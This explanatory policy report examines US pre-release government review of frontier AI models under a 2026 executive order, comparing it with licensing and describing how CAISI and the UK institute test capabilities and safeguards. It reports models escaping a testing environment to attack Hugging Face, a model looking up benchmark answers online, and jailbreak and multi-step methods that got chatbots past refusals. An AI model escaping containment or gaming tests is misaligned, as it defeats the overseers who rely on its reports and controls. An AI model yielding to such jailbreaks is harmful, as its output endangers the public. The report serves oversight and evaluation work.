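# Pre-release government review of AI models through trusted partners, compared with licensing

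## What pre-release review is and how the United States came to use it

Pre-release review is a government's examination of an AI model before the developer releases it to the public. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Governments want to see these models early because a model that is good at writing software is usually also good at finding security flaws in it. Once the model is public, criminals and foreign intelligence services can use it as easily as the people who repair the flaws. A government that sees the model some weeks ahead can patch its own systems and warn others. It may also ask the developer for changes or a delay.

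The United States has had a voluntary pre-release review scheme since the summer of 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. Selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get access next, followed by everyone else. No statute requires developers to take part. People disagree about whether the scheme is a mild alternative to licensing or licensing under another name.

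### Four ways to govern a release

Under licensing, the law forbids release until an authority approves it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A president cannot create such a system for AI by order alone. As Just Security pointed out, that would require an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

A disclosure law requires developers to publish or report safety information, such as test results or their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, but they don't need approval to release a model. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is an example.

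A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no statute makes enforceable in itself. On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

Under voluntary review with early access, the developer lets officials examine the model, then gives it to trusted partners in a limited preview (a release to selected organisations only), and only then releases it generally. This involves much more than a promise, because officials examine the model itself and some outsiders get access before the general release.

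| Regime | Who can stop a release | What happens to a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The licensing authority, by withholding approval | Release is illegal, and the authority can seek penalties or a court order |
| Disclosure law | Nobody, under the disclosure law itself | The developer may still release, but risks a fine for the missing report |
| Voluntary commitment | Only the developer | Bad publicity and lost goodwill |
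| Voluntary review with early access for partners | On paper, only the developer | Nothing under the scheme itself; the government may turn to other powers, or take its business elsewhere |

Voluntary review can become de facto licensing when the government also holds a backstop power, a separate legal power that it can use against a developer that declines the review or fails it. If developers expect officials to use that power, they may wait for approval that no law requires. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August 2026, argued that the United States already had such a system, in part because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market.

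### The stages in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, implies four stages:

1. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", the order's name for a model that falls under the review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, on the basis of a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
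2. **Government access.** The developer gives federal agencies access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets and intellectual property. This is the review window.
3. **Partner access.** Trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together, get the model early, chiefly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. **General release.** The order has no provision on when or how this happens.

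The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order's phrase is release to "other trusted partners", where "other" seems to count the government as the first of them. Many reports missed the distinction between partner release and public release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* both described vetting for up to a month before public release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give the correct sequence.

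Suppose a developer wants its partners to have a model on 1 October. Under the order, it would open the model to the government on 1 September at the earliest. If the partners then have the model to themselves for two months, the public gets it on 1 December, three months after the government did. The order allows this because it sets no length for the partner stage. It also gives the government no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for giving its views on which partners may have it, as Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noticed in remarks quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. The 30-day limit therefore applies only to the stage before partners get the model, not to the total delay.

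The order also gives no date to count back from if a developer plans to go from government review straight to public release, with no partner stage. The detailed framework may cover this. The order gave the agencies 60 days to design it, and they finished by the beginning of August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

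### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to Mythos

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included a licensing body. Congress enacted neither proposal.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was closer to a disclosure law, since it gave officials information but no power to hold a model back. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* summarizes the order as asking developers to carry out safety evaluations and to report on models with potential military applications. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but testing by agreement continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department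 test their models, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

By then the argument had changed because of one model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones that the software's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos generally and instead gave it to a small group of technology companies and financial institutions, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. OpenAI soon did something similar with a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve,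 called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. The partner stage of the later order closely resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing.

The White House also intervened directly, blocking Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to press reports cited in Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. It had no specific legal authority to do so. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that the government could threaten to make an already bad relationship worse. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Kahn observed that officials did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access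 to its own, almost equally capable model.

By May 2026, a developer with a model like Mythos already faced government review, which matters for judging the order. It was still undecided whether that review would have rules.

### The 90-day draft and the 30-day order

Officials considered several stricter designs. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that one earlier draft would have required early government access to new models, and that some officials wanted to make review a condition of federal contracts. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested a system like the FDA's. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, criticized the idea on social media, writing that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

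LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarises a Politico report that three camps had formed inside the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI "czar" in March but still advised Trump, wanted as little intervention as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because he feared foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. Wiles and Bessent wanted developers to voluntarily let the government examine models before release. The agencies were also arguing over which of them would review the models, with the Commerce Department defending CAISI's role against the intelligence agencies.

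The draft that reached Trump's desk followed Wiles and Bessent's position. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Review was already voluntary in this draft, which included the clause that disclaims any mandatory licensing. The review window was up to 90 days, also counted before release to partners.

A developer waiting out a ninety-day review could see its rivals release their next models first. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, conceded that a developer that took part would ship later than one that did not, and cited Chilson's observation that six models had recently come out within three months. A technology-industry source also raised a diplomatic concern, telling Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026) that it was unclear whether a developer could share a model with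 allied governments for their own safety tests during the ninety days.

Trump was due to sign on 21 May with technology executives around him, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. According to Kahn, Sacks argued that voluntary vetting would work as de facto licensing and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Semafor added that officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff were receptive to the industry's push. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

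The industry was divided, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the draft. Part of Trump's base wanted something much stronger. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had signed a letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release, which amounts to licensing. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The exact figures deserve some caution because the institute campaigns on the risks of AI.

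Frazier and Rozenshtein argued against dropping the draft, and their argument seems the better one. They argued that without an order, the government would keep getting access to models through back channels, case by case, and would improvise something harsher after a serious AI-enabled attack. On this view, people who opposed the draft because they feared arbitrary control over releases were helping to preserve that control.

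Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order within days. WIRED reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models would only become more powerful. After a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, which Sacks joined by telephone, Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough support in the industry. He signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

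The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the released executive order and found two notable differences. The window fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the order added the Secretary of Commerce, alongside the head of a standards agency within that department, to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* described the text as significantly pared back. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had secured the voluntary framework and, with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause against licensing. Both were already in the May draft, the clause word for word, so if Sacks was responsible for them, he had secured them before 21 May.

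Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer", because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. That is plausible if the government's 30 days overlap with testing that a developer would do anyway, and if designation and the choice of partners go quickly. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had reduced the delay but lost the larger dispute, since Trump had signed practically the same document. Ball also thought the concession was small, and considered the order a mistake that laid the groundwork for licensing. He asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether the review would be long enough to identify the risks.

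Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all welcomed the order. On the same day, OpenAI went further in a strategy paper that called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was motivated by business interests as well as safety concerns, since large, well-funded companies can handle such testing more easily than smaller rivals.

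The signed order does not say what to do about a model that the reviewers judge dangerous. Mitchell's sources had predicted on 20 May that the order would put off that decision. Section 3 provides for designating a model, examining it and choosing who gets it early.

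## Which models are covered

Executive Order 14409 directs officials to build a test of how good a model is at hacking and to decide what score makes it a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The test and the score are both secret.

### The test in the order

Section 3(a) required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks, to build the classified test, which the order calls a "benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the tasks here presumably include finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, after consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology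 adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The Commerce Department has a say in building the test, but the NSA director does not have to consult it on the determination.

Read literally, the "determination" in the White House text is about where the threshold lies, not about whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists took it to mean both, and objected that one official would set the standard and also decide which models meet it, with nobody outside government equipped to catch errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money, but they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies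 than of the NSA.

A developer may not learn its model's result, since the order has officials share assessments only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports Abundance Institute head Christopher Koopman's complaint that developers can decline the programme but not the label. He is right about the text, but the NSA can't run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless somebody gives it access, and normally only the developer can. The label is therefore mainly a risk for models that are already on sale or in a limited preview. The order attaches no duty to the label, although customers and other agencies might still react to it.

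### The framework of August 2026

The White House has kept the detailed framework private, although The Next Web pointed out that only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Most of what is publicly known comes from people briefed on a 4 August meeting between officials and AI companies. They told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "Closed-source" here means that the developer does not release the trained parameters. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

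The Wall Street Journal's sources described a narrower standard, based on cybersecurity and hacking capabilities as measured by performance benchmarks (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). They expected the framework to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside it. They also thought that a developer and the White House could disagree about what counts as state of the art. The government's definition was still unclear in September, when a source told Axios that it was basically "you know what I mean".

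"State of the art" also differs from the order's threshold because it moves as the best models improve, while the threshold is a fixed level on a benchmark. The Center for American Progress likewise described "frontier" as a moving benchmark. If a smaller company matched the original Claude Mythos's hacking ability in 2027, when the leaders were far ahead, its model would still cross a threshold set at Mythos's level but would not be state of the art.

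Whether to review a model that only matches one released a year earlier depends on what the review is for. If the aim is to give defenders a head start, there is little reason to examine it, because attackers can already get something as good and defenders have had a year to repair their software. A fixed threshold would also bring in more models each year, until the NSA was examining ordinary products. If the aim is to check safeguards, however, a model with weak ones is worth examining even if its abilities are not new. The order's emphasis on early access for defenders fits a test relative to existing models better than a fixed threshold.

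The relative test mostly helps smaller developers, because many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework and avoid the delay. But they may not know that they are outside it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Theresa Payton, who was chief information officer in the George W. Bush White House, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". The order allows a small company to ask the government whether its model is covered, but the company first has to suspect that it should ask, and one in regular contact with the NSA is more likely to know.

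### Capability tests and compute thresholds

Earlier rules mostly used a different measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. De Mooy (2026) gives the main thresholds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 use the same figure. The EU AI Act, which requires incident reporting and imposes other duties for the most powerful models, uses 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

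Developers can estimate the computation in advance with a standard formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that it trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct each parameter. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.) Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

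6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

Training the model would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the EU threshold and 10% below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The developer knows this before it has spent anything on training. It also knows that the model would stay just under the American threshold if trained on 33 trillion tokens and exceed it at 34 trillion.

This predictability is the great advantage of a compute line, but it also lets developers plan to stay below the line. A more serious problem is that training after the main run can take little computation and still change what the model can do. This later training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever worked. Suppose the developer in the example uses another 5% of computation on reinforcement learning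 with hacking exercises. The total rises to 9.45 × 10²⁵, still below the American line, but the model may have gone from mediocre to dangerous. A legislature might well require later training to count towards the total, but that does not help here because the extra amount is so small.

De Mooy adds that any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. Such a threshold also wrongly covers large models that are not especially good at hacking.

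A capability test measures danger regardless of how the developer produced it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that a government benchmark of this kind is a firmer basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, and that even a mandatory regime could use it. The paper seems right about the choice of measure.

The drawback of keeping the government's test secret is that a developer can't predict whether its model will be covered, even once the model is finished. This makes it hard to plan a launch date or promise one to customers. Publishing the test would solve only part of the problem, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

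Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledged that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. This justifies hiding the test questions, and perhaps the exact pass mark, but not withholding all public indication of which models might be covered. De Mooy points to export controls, where for decades the government has published figures such as the length of encryption keys so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy proposes the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability followed by classified tests. The screen could be crude, because a harmless model that it flagged would only have to go through the classified tests, and officials could adjust the screen as the technology changed.

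### Other dangers, and models that stay inside the company

The benchmark in the order measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not cross the threshold. The framework's phrase "national security risks" is broad enough to include biology, though Ramkumar's sources spoke only of cybersecurity and hacking. For now, the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the strongest general-purpose models tend to be strong in several fields at once. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is a version of Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in biology and AI research as well as in cyber. A specialised biology model would still fall below the threshold. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* recommends similar benchmarks for biological weapons and other dangers once models become capable enough.

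The institute is mainly concerned with models that a company uses but has not released. It estimates that in early 2026 the best of these were about two months ahead of anything the public could use. Some delay before release is unavoidable because engineers need time to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. During such a delay, the company's staff can use the model, and a foreign intelligence service might steal it. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model.

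The review window cannot deal with this well because it exists only if the developer plans to give the model to partners. Developers can ask about models "under development", but the order does not specify whether asking involves giving access. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes sense if the purpose is to test the product customers will get, since an early version may behave differently, but it also means the government sees the model late.

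In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell. An unreleased model was involved, as Nolan noted, so a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the incident.

The America First Policy Institute suggests three remedies. Officials could read the words "under development" as covering any model that matches or beats its developer's best existing model. The president could require access to such models, although it is doubtful that he could do so without Congress. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models, including benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to them. Monthly reports would be the easiest to start with,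 and officials could at least use them to decide when to ask for more.

In practice the government already looks beyond the framework. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, which was internal research with no launch to review. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused.

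### Why open-weight models are exempt

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The exemption covers Chinese models too, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026). It may not be permanent. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering including open models later.

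One argument for the exemption is that a review would achieve little. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* observed that anyone can download an open model and strip out its safeguards, so a government check of them would be close to pointless. But a review is also meant to give defenders time to prepare. They could use a month's head start on a powerful open model just as well as on a closed one, and arguably they need it more. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The only chance to act on a dangerous open model is therefore before release, whereas a company can switch off a closed model later.

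A better argument is that open models are not yet good enough to matter for this purpose. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted that open models still trailed the best American closed models. If so, the state-of-the-art condition would exclude most of them from review anyway, and the exemption makes little difference for now. It will matter much more if an open model reaches the frontier. Nolan described the newest ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to it.

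The administration also has an economic motive. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Nvidia and other American developers of open models compete with cheap Chinese ones, and a review would slow only the American developers.

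Critics say the exemption helps China anyway. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of American companies with closed models more than Chinese competition.

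The criticism is partly misplaced. A voluntary scheme depends on companies that want the US government's goodwill, and Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to submit their models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Including open models would have delayed American developers but not Chinese ones. Chinese companies can gain an edge from the review of American closed models, which the exemption for open models does not change.

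The security problem remains, because a Chinese open model that matched Mythos would reach attackers without any warning to American defenders. US officials could download and test it on the day of its release, but so could everyone else. According to Axios, the administration has at various times considered restricting dealings with Chinese developers through the Commerce Department's Entity List, making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, and officially warning against using the models. These measures might reduce American businesses' use of Chinese models, but they would do little about a criminal who has already downloaded one.

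Some American developers of open models worry instead that the exemption will hurt them. They told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. They were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

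## What the government does with a model during the review window

During the review window, government staff test a model that no customer has used yet. Executive Order 14409 has one clause on how they should handle the model, and the rest of the procedure is in the unpublished framework. But CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre) and its British counterpart have published evaluations of other models, which give a good idea of what testers can learn in a few weeks.

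### What the developer hands over

Under the order, a developer gives access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, agencies would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials from across the administration, rather than a single office, would carry out the review.

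It is unclear whether the agencies get a copy of the model or only a connection to it. The mention of storage suggests a copy, but for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services and downloaded only the Chinese open-weight ones. A copy would let the NSA run its classified test without sending the questions through a company's servers, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal the model from. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could become a target. It added that participating companies might face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

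The limit on use matters because the agencies that examine a model may also want to use it. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. An intelligence agency with early access to a model that is unusually good at hacking will be tempted to try it on foreign systems. Nobody outside the briefings knows whether the framework forbids this. The order gives developers no right to sue if an agency breaks the terms, so their protection depends on any agreements they sign with the agencies and on general law.

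The near-final versions that officials asked for let testers examine the safeguards that customers will encounter. They are less useful for measuring what the model can do, because a model that refuses to write an attack gets the same score as one that can't write it. Testers need two versions, one as customers will get it and one with the refusals turned down. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI's agreements allow developers to supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

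### Who does the testing

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, but its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

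CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, and Congress has never given it permanent legal standing. It depends on agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though Meta was not among the five.

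CAISI has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job in April 2026. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

Soon after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. They also had CAISI take down the announcement of the May agreements. It continued to test models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

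The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the latter with the UK AI Security Institute. The public therefore has recent test results for Chinese models that CAISI examined after their release, but not for the American models that it examines beforehand. This is awkward for a voluntary scheme, because customers and smaller developers can't see what a review consists of or how strict it is.

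CAISI also gets only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, but while the findings stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened them.

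On the same figures, the UK institute has about $80 million a year, although Britain has far fewer leading AI companies. It can't compel developers to hand over models either, but it still gets good access. In their joint work on Kimi K3, the two institutes compared it with American models whose outer safeguards were off, which only the developers could have arranged. The budget gap overstates the British advantage in cyber testing, because the order gives the NSA a leading role there, and the NSA has far more money and hacking expertise than CAISI. The NSA has no comparable expertise in biology.

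### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures how well a model does a task when it tries and nothing stops it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their first results a week later. Reviewers could run the same kind of test on an unreleased model, although this assessment was not a review under the order.

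One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score counts milestones, from crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

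The other part, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. They also noted that the simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists.

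To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI puts them on a common scale:

ratio of the odds of solving a task = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model solves half of the tasks, which is odds of 1 to 1, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91% of them. On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Officials could also use this kind of comparison to see whether a new model gives attackers anything they don't already have.

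Biological and chemical capability is harder to test, because testers can't have a model help make a real weapon to see whether it works, so they use substitutes. The UK institute asks models open-ended questions and has them write laboratory protocols and work out why experiments failed. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now do better than experts with doctorates in all three. This is worrying, but it does not show how far a novice with the model would get in an actual laboratory. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has less on this, because its capability tests cover biology and chemistry only as part of general science exams. CAISI may well do more testing in private, since its remit includes biological and chemical weapons.

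Thirty days is enough for a standard set of capability tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's report is dated 8 July, though one figure in it is from 17 July. In about a month, CAISI had run nine capability benchmarks, several tests of safeguards, and tests of whether attackers could hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails or documents. It had the benchmarks ready and didn't need to negotiate for access. In a review of an American model, setup may take some of the 30 days.

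The scores are best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* stresses that results depend heavily on the prompts, the tools around the model, the time it gets and the skill of the user. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, and its mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI did not use a prompt supplied by Z.ai. After release, some of the thousands of users looking for better prompts and tools will find them.

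Testers who make too few attempts can also miss an ability that an attacker could find by continuing to try. If a model can complete a network attack one time in ten, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a tester who stops after ten attempts would miss the ability about a third of the time.

Scores can also be too high. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three tasks on an older hacking benchmark by looking up the answers online. To catch this, testers have to go through the records of what the model did, which takes time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as models improved.

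### Testing the safeguards

Even a very capable model may be safe to sell if it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Developers train models to refuse, and many add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A safeguard test measures how easily a user can get past these safeguards, so the test has to use the version that customers will get.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. It then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to get around refusals. The model refused most of the requests both times. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no malicious framing, it never refused, even over hundreds of steps. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers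 were right.

Each of the 30 hacking requests was a single message. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned about such tests because people extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may comply by the fifth.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took an approach closer to that of a patient attacker. In spring 2026 its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to one about the electrical grid. The investigators met some resistance with all four, such as refusals or a suspended account, but got past it every time. They had usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours, MeriTalk (2026) reported when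 GAO released its findings on 18 November. GAO checked the resulting plans with help from experts and judged the plans largely viable.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and could not compare the four products. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some of the chatbots' information was wrong, including an event date and several maps. The most serious limitation is the lack of a comparison group. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) cites Anthropic's objection that, without one, GAO could not measure "uplift", or how much the chatbots added to what a person could already find out. The test is therefore strong evidence that the safeguards could fail,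 but weak evidence about the danger of an attack.

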